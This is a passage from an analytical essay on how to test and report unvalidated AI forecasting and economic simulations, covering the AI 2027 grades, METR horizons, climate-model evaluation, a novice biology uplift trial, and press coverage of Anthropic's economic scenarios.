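| 24 months | 10 hours | 38 hours |
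| 36 months | 64 hours | 5 years |

The curves reach Lifland's threshold three years apart, but after one year they differ by about a fifth, roughly the size of METR's correction. By the time the difference is large, the faster curve is beyond the range where METR trusts its measurements. A slightly different doubling time could also hide the early difference.

Longer tasks would solve only part of the problem. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike much of the work at an AI company. Jurkovic found that on METR tasks of more than an hour, AI's best success rate on the messier ones matched the rate it had reached about seven months earlier on the tidier ones. On shorter tasks the lag was 15 months. AI might therefore reach a one-month horizon on tidy tasks well before it could take over a month of an engineer's real work.

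### Grading the scenario's first year

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Overall, progress on the quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted.

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
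| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| When the leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, so the graders averaged within each category before averaging across categories. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. The graders also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they estimate that the transition at the 65% pace would fall between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

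Some of the low grades are poor measures of how fast AI improved. The grade for AI's boost to AI research was 17%, mostly because the builders now think their estimate for early 2025, the starting point, was too high, as one of them explained in a reply at Second Thoughts. They wrote the scenario before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. AI Futures Project now puts the boost in late 2025 at about the level it had originally assumed for the start of that year. SWE-bench Verified also counted some correct solutions as failures. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems AI often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59% of them, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

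The grade for time horizon is the most relevant to the simulation, and it has two values. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 program, counting only runs that produce a superhuman coder in March 2027. It grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the erroneous graph. The first comparison is a better test of the simulation, but most readers saw the graph, and the simulation's builders worked out the typical run only later.

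Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace too. For example, AI agents that could order food or fill in spreadsheets appeared in 2025 but didn't catch on widely, as predicted. This deserves some credit, though the graders were judging their own work and admit that one prediction, about how companies train AI to follow a written specification, was already true when they made it. A detailed story can also be wrong in many places even if its main idea is right. Lifland told AXRP that the specific goal the story gives the AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

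For 2026, the scenario has the leading company reach $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Revenue seems to have passed that mark before the end of the year. In *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), Reuters cited a single source for Anthropic's annualised revenue as of the end of July. Valuations were still below the scenario's figure. Another Reuters report said that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September.

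### Details, inputs and the final date

Good predictions about revenue or computer-using agents support the simulation only weakly, because it doesn't calculate either. It does use a doubling time as an input, with a median of 4.5 months, and that has held up well so far. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, and the AI Futures Project's own *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) put it at 4 to 4.5 months.

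The predicted speed-up of AI research has matched events less well, as its low grade suggests, but the evidence is poor. AI slowed programmers down in METR's trial, but in a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median estimate was that AI doubled their coding output. Neither the trial nor the survey measured the speed of AI research as a whole, which also depends on computing power for experiments.

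Lifland's median estimate of the required horizon is about 80 times Jurkovic's, and no measurement so far supports one over the other because both are far above anything METR can measure. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, this disagreement alone moves the date by more than two years, and even a perfect forecast of the doubling time would not resolve it.

A forecast can therefore be accurate in the near term and still get the final date badly wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes a similar point about benchmark forecasts. Someone who expects advanced AI to arrive late need not expect slow progress on benchmarks, because she may think benchmarks are a poor guide to how close advanced AI is.

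The scenario's March 2027 date for a superhuman coder is still in the future. If none exists by then, the scenario's date will have been wrong, but the simulation won't have been refuted, because even its original version put a 45% chance on a date after 2027. When they published, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered 2027 the single most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

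### What revisions do to the evidence

By the end of 2025, the team had replaced the simulation with the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The late-2030 median mentioned earlier came from Lifland's inputs and is for full automation of coding, a milestone similar but not identical to the superhuman coder. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's own median was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. AI Futures Project had by then published a clarification of how its forecasts had changed, because people kept misunderstanding them.

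Revising a forecast after a surprise is sensible, but the revised model can't be tested against that surprise because it was calibrated on it. The team's new model has to be tested on events from 2026 onward, and the 2025 grades apply to the April 2025 version.

Correcting a bug is different because the right answer doesn't depend on events. But people find bugs selectively, and a bug that improves the fit everywhere may never make anyone suspicious. The research speed-up bug came to light because the simulation gave absurd results for the past. It had also made the steady-doubling curve fit METR's oldest data too well, so fixing it made that fit worse. The fix greatly improved the fit of the faster-than-exponential curve, which Lifland attributes largely to luck, since nobody had checked that fit before publication.

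Modelers can also adjust a flexible model to fit almost any surprise. After a slow year, they could lengthen the doubling time, raise the required horizon or assume less help from AI in research. All three changes would restore the fit, but they imply different dates. With steady doubling, lengthening the doubling time from 4.5 to 6 months adds two years to Lifland's 73 months, while letting growth speed up by 10% per doubling subtracts three years. A reader who knows only that the revised model fits the data can't tell how many other revisions would also have fit.

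The AI Futures Project has made its forecasts easier to check than most forecasters do. It kept the original forecast online with dated corrections, published the code and paid critics $500 each for finding mistakes. It has also stated in advance that, if events follow the scenario's timetable, the 80% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about three working weeks in the original model and about a year in the new one. The figures differ by a factor of 17, although both come from runs in which AI automates coding in early 2027. It may be impossible to tell which is closer using METR's current tasks.

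## Choosing a test when the outcome has not happened yet

The best test of a forecast is to compare it with what happens, but governments and companies have to make many decisions about AI before the predicted outcomes occur. Some tests can be done earlier, and the right ones depend on what someone wants to claim from the forecast.

### What each kind of claim needs

A conditional claim can be true even if its assumptions are false, so establishing it requires only a valid derivation and a program that carries out the derivation correctly.

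A forecast claim states its conclusion without an "if". Evidence for every premise the conclusion depends on can justify this, and so can a record of earlier forecasts of the same kind that mostly came true. With such a record, people can rely on the model even if some of its premises are false. Weather forecasters have one because they can check their forecasts every day. The AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027* begins such a record for AI timelines, but it covers a single year and provides little evidence about the arrival of a superhuman coder.

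A policy claim compares a future with some intervention to a future without it, and only one of them will happen. Supporting the claim therefore requires causal evidence, ideally from a trial that assigns the intervention at random. Jackson and colleagues also mention do-calculus, Judea Pearl's mathematical method for predicting the effects of interventions from a diagram of what causes what. The modeller still needs evidence that the diagram is right.

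| Claim | Test it needs | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | A valid derivation and verified code | With *GATE*'s default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027 |
| An input matters most | Sensitivity analysis, with realistic ranges and more than one set of equations | The number of agents per unit of hardware matters most to Sytsma's growth gap |
| An outcome is possible | One run that produces it, and a reason to think its assumptions can all hold together | Superintelligence could arrive within months of AI taking over AI research |
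| Forecast | Verified code, plus evidence for the premises or a record for the outputs | Between 103 and 306 AI systems will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 |
| Policy | Verified code, plus causal evidence about the intervention | Keeping language models away from novices would reduce the number who can make a virus |

### Why a good fit to the past is not enough

Modellers often support a forecast by showing that their model reproduces past data. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) explains why this is weak evidence. Its examples are models of groundwater and rock chemistry, including some that governments use to judge whether a nuclear waste site is safe, but the argument applies to any simulation of a complicated system.

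Their main point is that different models can fit the same record. In the toy forecast, suppose again that the level was 2.5 units at the end of 2023 and 10 at the end of 2025. One forecaster assumes that the level doubles every year, while another assumes that growth slows as the level approaches a ceiling of 100.

| End of year | Doubling every year | Slowing towards a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|
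| 2023 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2024 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 10 | 10 |
| 2026 | 20 | 18.8 |
| 2030 | 320 | 81 |

Both models fit the record, and they differ within it only in 2024, by an amount that a small measurement error would hide. But only the first model ever passes the threshold of 500, which it does in 2031.

A model can also fit past data because two of its errors cancel out, and the modeller often cannot tell. Small errors in the inputs may have no visible effect over the years with data but a large effect over a longer period. Even a model that describes the past correctly can fail if conditions change.

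As a precaution, modellers often calibrate a model on one part of the data and test it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model usually fits the rest poorly, so modellers adjust the inputs again until the fit improves. The test data has then become part of the calibration. A holdout test counts only if the modeller doesn't adjust the model afterwards, or reports the first result along with the improved one.

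They draw a stronger conclusion themselves, that verification and validation of models of natural systems are impossible because treating a successful prediction as proof is a logical fallacy. If a woman says she will stay at home when it rains, finding her at home doesn't prove that it is raining. The logic is correct, but it applies to every scientific theory. They accept that a model becomes more probable as its successful predictions grow in number and variety, and even this weaker support would be valuable for a decision about AI.

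### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas described a related problem in 1976. Economists had measured how quantities such as inflation and unemployment moved together in the past, and used these relations to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas pointed out that the relations result from people's decisions, which depend partly on the policies people expect. If a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers and employers start to expect it and adjust wages, and unemployment may not fall as it did before.

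A good forecasting record can't establish what a new policy would do, because a model may predict well while a policy stays the same and then fail when the policy changes. Suppose a government taxed all training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have a reason to get more out of smaller runs, so the old relation between the size of a run and the abilities of the resulting AI would probably no longer hold.

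A similar problem arises when AI itself changes the conditions. The 17% that Korinek and colleagues use in their modest scenario, for how effectively people search outside their own group of occupations, comes from past data. In those data, 19% of job-finders from cognitive occupations moved to the other group, and 11% moved the opposite way. These shares correspond to odds of 0.23 and 0.12, and the model combines them as follows:

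√(0.23 × 0.12) = 0.17

But the people in those data lost or left their jobs for ordinary reasons. Korinek and colleagues expect workers displaced by AI to have a harder time, partly because a large share of one group would be searching at the same time for jobs that don't exist yet. The displaced workers would also differ from those in the data. Unemployed sales and office workers found jobs outside the cognitive group 28% of the time, compared with only 10% for managers and professionals. A figure fitted to the managers and professionals would be about 0.09.

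They therefore lower the figure to 0.08 and 0.04 in the other two scenarios. This is sensible, but nobody has measured a value of 0.04 anywhere. Past data best support the input for the modest scenario and least support the input for the scenario that departs most from the past.

### Judging a model on the inputs that occurred

Climate scientists have faced a similar question for longer. A climate model can be right about how the atmosphere responds to carbon dioxide and still predict the wrong temperature, because its builders misjudged how much carbon dioxide people would emit. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to separate errors in the modeled response from errors in the assumed emissions.

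They collected 17 projections of global temperature, the earliest from 1970 and the latest from 2001, and compared each with what happened between its publication and 2017, or the end of the projection if that came first. Nobody could have tuned the models to these later temperatures. The first comparison was between projected and observed warming over time. The second took account of forcing, which is the change in the earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and similar influences, measured in watts per square metre. For every model and for the real world, they calculated:

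implied warming from doubled CO2 = 3.7 × temperature change / change in forcing

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% interval for the difference between the two included zero.

| Comparison | Consistent | Too much warming | Too little warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming for a given change in forcing | 14 | 2 | 1 |

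The best-known case is a projection that James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988. His middle scenario, which he thought the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. It also assumed that forcing, the effect of emissions and other influences on the Earth's energy balance, would rise 27% faster than it did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model produced roughly 21% too much warming for a given change in forcing, an error within the uncertainty of the observations. A little over half of the total error came from the assumption about forcing.

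The rise from 10 to 14 overstates how much better the models look. Hausfather and colleagues also scored the size of each model's errors, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for doing no better than predicting no change. The average score was 0.69 in both comparisons. Uncertainty in the estimates of past forcing widened the range around the score for 13 of the 17 projections, and a wider range makes it harder to find a model inconsistent with observations.

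The second comparison also exposed errors that had cancelled out. Four models from the 1970s made the atmosphere respond too strongly because they ignored the time the oceans take to warm up. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low. Their temperature projections were still right. Oreskes and colleagues warned about this situation, and someone who checked only the temperatures would have missed the errors.

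The same test would suit the Anthropic Institute's model, in which the user enters how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it and how much it helps. In 2029, an economist could enter the measured values for 2028 and check whether the equations produce that year's GDP, wages and unemployment. If they do, the model will have passed the test, regardless of which scenario was closest.

The test is harder to interpret for *GATE*, because investment in AI is an output of the model, not an input like emissions. Running the model with actual spending would leave its largest known error out of the test. Modellers should say before the data arrive which quantities they are predicting and which they take as given, because otherwise they can blame any failed forecast on an input.

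Dividing one number by another, as the climate method does, won't work for such a model either. That method assumes that warming is roughly proportional to forcing, and it failed for Hansen's lowest scenario, in which forcing stops rising after 2000. Growth models of AI have feedback loops and thresholds, so someone has to rerun the model with the actual inputs. This is possible only if the builders have published the code or are willing to rerun it themselves.

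### Testing one component

When the whole outcome lies in the future, researchers may still be able to test one part of the model. For example, risk models of AI misuse require an estimate of how much AI raises a person's chance of success, which an experiment can measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind.

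Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters for dangerous questions switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to make a harmless virus that laboratories use routinely. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

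Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' chance of success by about three-quarters, and also with AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval around this result is too wide to conclude that AI doesn't help. So few people finished that Hong and colleagues had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, a study would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 10% one.

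The trial also provides evidence about expert judgement, which supplies most of the inputs to risk models. Beforehand, biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. At those rates, about 21 of the 77 people with AI and nine of the other 76 would have finished, but only four and five did. Chance could plausibly explain the shortfall in the group without AI, but not the one in the group with it, so the experts clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI. The ratio of their predictions, 27/12 or 2.25, still lies inside the trial's interval, so they could have been roughly right about how much AI helps while underestimating how hard the work is.

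Some of the other results favour AI. Among people with AI, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate carries less weight than the main result, but it is probably the best single figure for a modeller to use.

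Using the trial's result in a risk model takes several further steps. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Participants did the tasks separately, not as one combined project. The trial also didn't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how much damage they would do. The AI is out of date, too. Participants started with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case for the most advanced AI.

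The trial is still causal evidence, because access to AI was assigned at random. It bears directly on the policy claim in the table above, that keeping language models away from novices would reduce the number who can make a virus. But we can't tell from it whether such a rule would have had any effect in mid-2025.

### Looking for early signs

A model sometimes implies that certain changes will come before the main event. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus used such changes to assess whether growth was about to explode. He defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. In his growth model, this happens if computers can easily replace other inputs, meaning that the elasticity of substitution is above 1. Before then, among other changes, the owners of capital should receive a growing share of income.

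Nordhaus checked seven such signs in US data and found two of them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, updated monthly, continues the exercise with twelve indicators. In the 1 July 2026 update, six were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present."

| Sign | Nordhaus, 2015 | Stanford, July 2026 |
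|---|---|---|
| Productivity grows faster | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | Strong |
| Information technology and other intellectual property become a larger share of capital | Yes | Mild on two measures, strong on one |
| Capital grows faster than output | No | Dropped |
| Capital goods get cheaper at a faster rate | No | Not used |
| Wages grow faster | No | Not used |
| Spending shifts to fast-improving industries | No | Not used |
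| Real interest rates rise | Not used | Mild |
| Electricity generation grows faster | Not used | Mild |

The two "strong" results are weaker evidence than the label suggests. The lab compares each indicator with what it would expect if the indicator had stayed near its 2010 level, so a trend that began long before modern AI and continued can count as strong evidence. According to the lab's notes, this happened in both cases. An indicator is "mild" from the 80th percentile of the expected range and "strong" from the 95th, so even with no transformation, two or three of the twelve indicators would be mild or strong by chance, on average. A much higher count is less surprising if the indicators tend to move together. Six indicators were mild or strong, which is above the average, but some of them are continuing an old trend.

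The reassuring results also have a problem. Nordhaus estimated how far away the singularity is by assuming that capital's share of income would keep rising at its recent pace of 0.47 percentage points a year. At that pace it reaches 80%, where growth takes off in his model, around 2100. But he was testing the hypothesis that such changes speed up, and a constant pace rules that out. The date shows how far the economy had to go in 2015 but is poor evidence of how long it will take.

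The Stanford Digital Economy Lab started from the six indicators in Nordhaus's 2021 journal version and dropped three. Two were too hard to measure. The third, the ratio of capital to output, might rise at first as companies build data centres before AI can do much, then fall later as each unit of capital produces more. The lab was right to drop it, because an indicator that can move either way can't count against the hypothesis.

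### When data can tell two scenarios apart

Even a well-chosen indicator can't help distinguish between competing forecasts until their predictions for it differ by more than its normal variation. In the Anthropic Institute's model, almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek and colleagues write that AI's weak effects on jobs so far fit both a modest scenario and the beginning of an extreme one.

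A short calculation shows how little a year of growth data can settle. Suppose one scenario predicts growth of 2.1% for a certain year and another predicts 2.5%. (These figures are invented.) Growth also varies from year to year for other reasons, by a typical 1.5 percentage points. If growth turns out to be 2.5%, exactly as the second scenario predicted, the evidence favours that scenario by a factor of:

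e^(0.4² / (2 × 1.5²)) = 1.04

Here 0.4 is the gap between the two predictions, and the formula assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. Someone who had considered the two scenarios equally likely should now put the second at 51%. In the table below, growth matches the second scenario's prediction every year, and the last column shows how many years it takes for the evidence to favour that scenario by 20 to 1.

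| Gap between the predictions | Evidence from one year | Years needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 1.04 to 1 | 85 |
| 1 point | 1.2 to 1 | 14 |
| 3 points | 7 to 1 | 2 |
| 12 points | About 80 trillion to 1 | 1 |

Nobody should take the last figure literally, because real economies have extreme years more often than a bell curve implies, but a gap of 12 points would be conclusive in practice. For the year to the start of 2030, growth is 2.4% in the modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one. One year of data would then be enough to tell modest from extreme. Telling modest from substantial would take about two years at that 3-point gap, and the economy would already have changed by then.

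The scenarios' inputs diverge before their outcomes do. The Anthropic Institute estimates that AI did about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. By the start of 2030, this share rises to 4%, 12% or 30%, depending on the scenario. The model uses an S-shaped curve, but if the share grew by a constant factor each year, it would be 2.6%, 4.8% or 8.1% in mid-2028. Surveys should be able to detect the threefold difference between the lowest and highest of these figures if they use the same question each time. The choice of question matters a lot, since 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, but those firms employed 32% of workers.

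In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Anton Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. The article adds that other economic shocks could hide the early signals. A recession in 2027 would obscure a small effect on GDP, though it would have less influence on how much work people do with AI. Economists can measure the inputs to see which scenario is closest, but they need later data to test the equations that turn those inputs into growth and unemployment.

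### What no present test reaches

Component tests cover only the components someone has thought of. Nuclear engineers showed in a 1975 reactor safety study that they could break a rare disaster into smaller failures and estimate the probability of each. Jackson and colleagues explain that this method works when people can list in advance how a system might fail. AI systems that do many kinds of work in open-ended settings don't meet that condition, and they can fail in ways that hide the error.

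No one can yet test premises about AI abilities far beyond today's, such as the time horizon a superhuman coder needs, or about how governments, companies and workers would behave in an economy growing by 15% a year. Trials and surveys can show what people do now, but Lucas's argument is a reason to expect them to behave differently in such an economy.

For catastrophes, even a long wait gives little information. Risk models have no outcomes to check against, and it is tempting to treat the absence of a disaster as a good sign. Suppose the world goes ten years without an AI catastrophe, and the risk is the same every year. At the usual 95% confidence level, this rules out only a yearly risk above 26%:

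(1 − 0.26)^10 = 0.05

Even an alarming yearly risk of 5% would leave a 60% chance of ten years without the event. The risk would probably also change from year to year, since AI would be far more capable in the tenth year than in the first.

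## Deciding how to use and report an unvalidated simulation

Students will use unvalidated simulations to choose careers, and governments will use them to plan unemployment benefits. Whether that is sensible depends on the decision and on how much of the model the decision relies on.

### Acting on a flawed model

titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* timelines code listed many technical faults, but what titotal most objected to was people basing life decisions on the forecast. Before acting on a model's predictions, titotal wants either a strong conceptual case for the model or validation against existing data. People who have neither should look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, and avoid actions that could "blow up in your face".

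The builders of the AI 2027 timelines forecast replied to titotal's critique that theirs was the "least bad" timelines model available, and others asked what titotal would use instead. Someone who ignores the forecast and stays in her job is also relying on a prediction, perhaps that her profession will last another thirty years, and she has probably never written it down or tested it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement about how closely a model has to match past data, and argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match.

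The defenders are right that doing nothing is also risky. But a detailed model can be worse than a hunch, because people trust it more. In the 2010s, European politicians justified austerity with an economics paper on government debt. The paper's case looked much weaker after other researchers found that a spreadsheet error had left five of 20 countries out of an average. Meeting titotal's standard doesn't guarantee reliable forecasts either, since a model can fit existing data and still fail when conditions change.

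An invented example shows when each side is right. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was about 55% in the original *AI 2027* simulation and 30% in the corrected one. Someone who trusts neither might estimate 10%. The table gives the value of three choices compared with doing nothing, in arbitrary units.

| Choice | If the coder arrives by then | If it doesn't | Average at 10% | Average at 30% | Average at 55% |
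|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry writes an emergency plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks | +19 | −1 | +1.0 | +5.0 | +10.0 |
| A student leaves her degree to work on AI safety | +15 | −10 | −7.5 | −2.5 | +3.8 |
| She takes a year's leave instead | +9 | −2 | −0.9 | +1.3 | +4.1 |

The ministry should write the plan whichever of the three probabilities is right, so it can act without settling the argument about the simulation. But if the student can't take leave, she should quit at 55% and stay at 30%, so the builders' own corrections reverse her decision. If she had acted on the first version, she would have left university partly because of a coding bug. A year's leave limits her loss if the forecast is wrong, and at 55% it is also slightly better than quitting. Taking leave is the kind of plan titotal recommends.

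Even the ministry needs a rough probability of early arrival, because the plan isn't worth writing if that probability is below 5%. One defender of the forecast made this point and complained that titotal never gives a probability. Another objection is that in AI policy there may be no plan that works well on every timeline. A person who expects human-level AI within a few years might join a government now, while one who expects it in thirty years might spend the next decade building expertise, and a compromise could work badly on both timelines. Someone choosing between these plans has to rely on judgement. The simulation can inform that judgement, but she shouldn't present her choice as a result of the simulation.

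Economic policy has decisions of both types. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* considers two cases and prioritizes expanded unemployment insurance in the milder one. In the other, where unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, the company expects governments to need lasting income replacement funded by new taxes. Anthropic also sorts its wider list of policy ideas by how fast AI changes the economy, with taxes on automation for moderate change and sovereign wealth funds for faster change.

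A government could pass a law now that raises unemployment benefits whenever unemployment goes above 6%, without knowing which of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios is closest. In the modest and substantial scenarios, unemployment in 2030 is 3.9% and 4.6%, so the law would cost almost nothing extra. In the extreme scenario it is 11.9%, so benefits would rise.

A plan to compensate workers out of AI-driven growth is much more sensitive to the simulation's inputs. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They also ran a case in which AI is only as capable and widely used as in the substantial scenario but displaces workers as it does in the extreme one, and capital expands slowly. GDP then rises by 7.2%, and the same compensation would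 take 84% of the gain. Every input in that run is within the ranges they consider.

### Adequate for one purpose and unfit for another

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that people should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than whether it is good in general. On this view, a model may be adequate for ranking options but not for estimating a probability.

The toy forecast can illustrate this. Suppose a regulator wants to reduce the chance that computing power passes the threshold by the end of 2030, and is considering two measures, a single 20% cut in the starting level and a one-year freeze on growth.

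| Yearly growth | No measure | 20% cut | One-year freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1.8 and 2.2 | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 31% | 21% | 0% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5, values near 2 more likely | 20% | 9% | 0% |
| Between 1 and 3 | 41% | 36% | 17% |

The freeze is at least as good as the cut in every row, so the regulator can rank the measures despite uncertainty about growth. But it would be wrong to tell the public that the risk without either measure is 31%, because other reasonable ranges give anything from 3% to 41%.

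Even the ranking could be wrong. If developers stockpiled chips during the freeze and caught up the following year, the freeze would achieve nothing by 2030. No row includes this possibility, because all four use the same growth equation.

Jackson and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI risk models. To find out whether a risk has passed a legal limit, a regulator needs a model that shows clearly what happens near that limit. To choose between safety measures, she needs one that accurately represents how each measure reduces harm. They warn that using a single model for both purposes could distort the answers.

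### What agreement among models adds

Participants in the workshop behind that paper came close to a consensus that the field should expect to need many risk models. Jackson and colleagues argue that people can be more confident in estimates that are similar across models built on different assumptions, and that disagreement between the models shows which assumptions matter most. They think agreement on rankings may be more useful for decisions than accurate totals.

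How much this agreement is worth depends on how independent the models are. Suppose there are two measures, nobody knows which is better, and each of three models has a 70% chance of picking the right one. If their errors are independent and all three pick A, the probability that A is better is:

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 93%

If all three models share a premise that determines their answer, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability stays at 70%. It therefore helps to list each model's premises, as in the earlier sections, and cross out the shared ones before counting how many models agree.

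In Korinek and colleagues' results, whether average wages rise depends on how easily the economy can add capital, but labour's share of income falls in all eight versions they ran to check this. It falls from 60% to between 55% and 57% in the substantial scenario, and to between 41% and 49% in the extreme one. The falling share is therefore the safer result to report. Still, all eight versions use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and leave out robots, so their agreement is not evidence for those assumptions.

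Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging several models, as weather forecasters do. In the method they cite, each model's weight depends on how well it predicts. AI risk models have no record of predictions to base weights on, so someone would have to choose them by judgement. The average might then look more objective than the models in it. Publishing the separate results next to the average would help.

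### How the "if" survived in the press

Korinek and colleagues write that their scenarios "are not predictions". Anthropic's public web page for the model mostly preserves this caveat. Readers enter their own expectations and see what the economy might look like "if your predictions come true". But the page also states unconditionally that the country's GDP "will grow", although the model leaves out recessions and financial crises.

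NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* presented the simulation's results as conditional. It described the model as a tool for testing assumptions and noted that the researchers don't say which outcome is more likely. It also reported that nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI in the extreme scenario. This is close to what the paper's main results imply, though they don't include the figure itself. Cognitive occupations employ 62% of workers and shrink by 21.5%, a loss equal to about 13% of all workers.

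Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told NPR in an interview that "this level of GDP growth" would give governments options they can't imagine today. He introduced this with an "if", but dropped the condition in his next sentence, "Policymakers should get ready to spend." That policy advice relies on the most extreme of three scenarios, none of which has an assigned probability.

Axios began with different paths for how AI "will transform the economy", although in the modest scenario AI matters about as much as the internet did. The next paragraph did present the scenarios as conditional, and the article ended by listing what they omit, including political opposition to data centres and job losses that weaken spending.

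Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, a Fortune newsletter, went further and explained that the model calculates GDP only from what the economy can produce, without asking whether anyone can afford to buy it. She also listed five things that the economist Ben Moll thinks would all have to go right for explosive growth:

- Automation spreads much faster than it has in the past.
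- People keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap.
- There is enough demand to absorb the extra output.
- No major AI-related cyber incident damages trust and investment.
- AI starts to improve itself through automated research.

A list like this is more useful to a reader than another growth figure, because she can watch for each item separately.

Tom's Guide dropped the condition from part of its headline, which begins *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* and continues "the economy gets 32% richer while workers get left behind". The article explains that there are three sets of assumptions. The headline's second half is also misleading about the extreme scenario, in which wages outside cognitive occupations are 34% higher than without AI.

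The most critical article, Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, called the extreme scenario an outlandish forecast. It also claimed that all three scenarios assume, to different degrees, that AI will soon put millions of people out of work. But unemployment is a result of the model, not an assumption, and in the modest scenario it rises by 0.1 percentage points, or a few hundred thousand people at most. "Millions" is accurate only for the extreme scenario and perhaps the substantial one.

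The article's best argument is about demand, which the model simply assumes. The economist Servaas Storm asked Truthdig where demand would come from if more than one in nine US workers were unemployed. Korinek and colleagues concede that their model can't produce a slump in which job losses reduce spending and cause more job losses. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as without AI while capital income is 81% higher, so the owners of capital would have to spend or invest most of the gain. Heavy investment could supply the demand for a time, so Storm goes too far when he says that fast growth and high unemployment can't occur together.

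Two of the article's comparisons are also shaky. Truthdig reports Storm's calculation that the extreme scenario needs productivity to rise by 42% in five years, or more than 9% a year. But a 42% rise over five years is 7.3% a year, and it comes to 9% a year only if it happens over four. The article also describes the modest scenario's productivity gain as seven times Acemoglu's forecast, but this compares output per worker with total factor productivity. Total factor productivity rises by 0.7% by 2030 in the modest scenario and by 0.66% over ten years in Acemoglu's forecast. If the 0.7% gain takes about four years, it is two to three times as fast as Acemoglu's.

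### The Iceberg Index

A second case involves a change in what the number measures. *The Iceberg Index* (2025), from MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, estimates that AI could technically perform work worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion. It counts a skill as automatable if language models can use existing tools for the relevant tasks. The 11.7% figure is therefore a measure of exposure, like the inputs to Acemoglu's formula.

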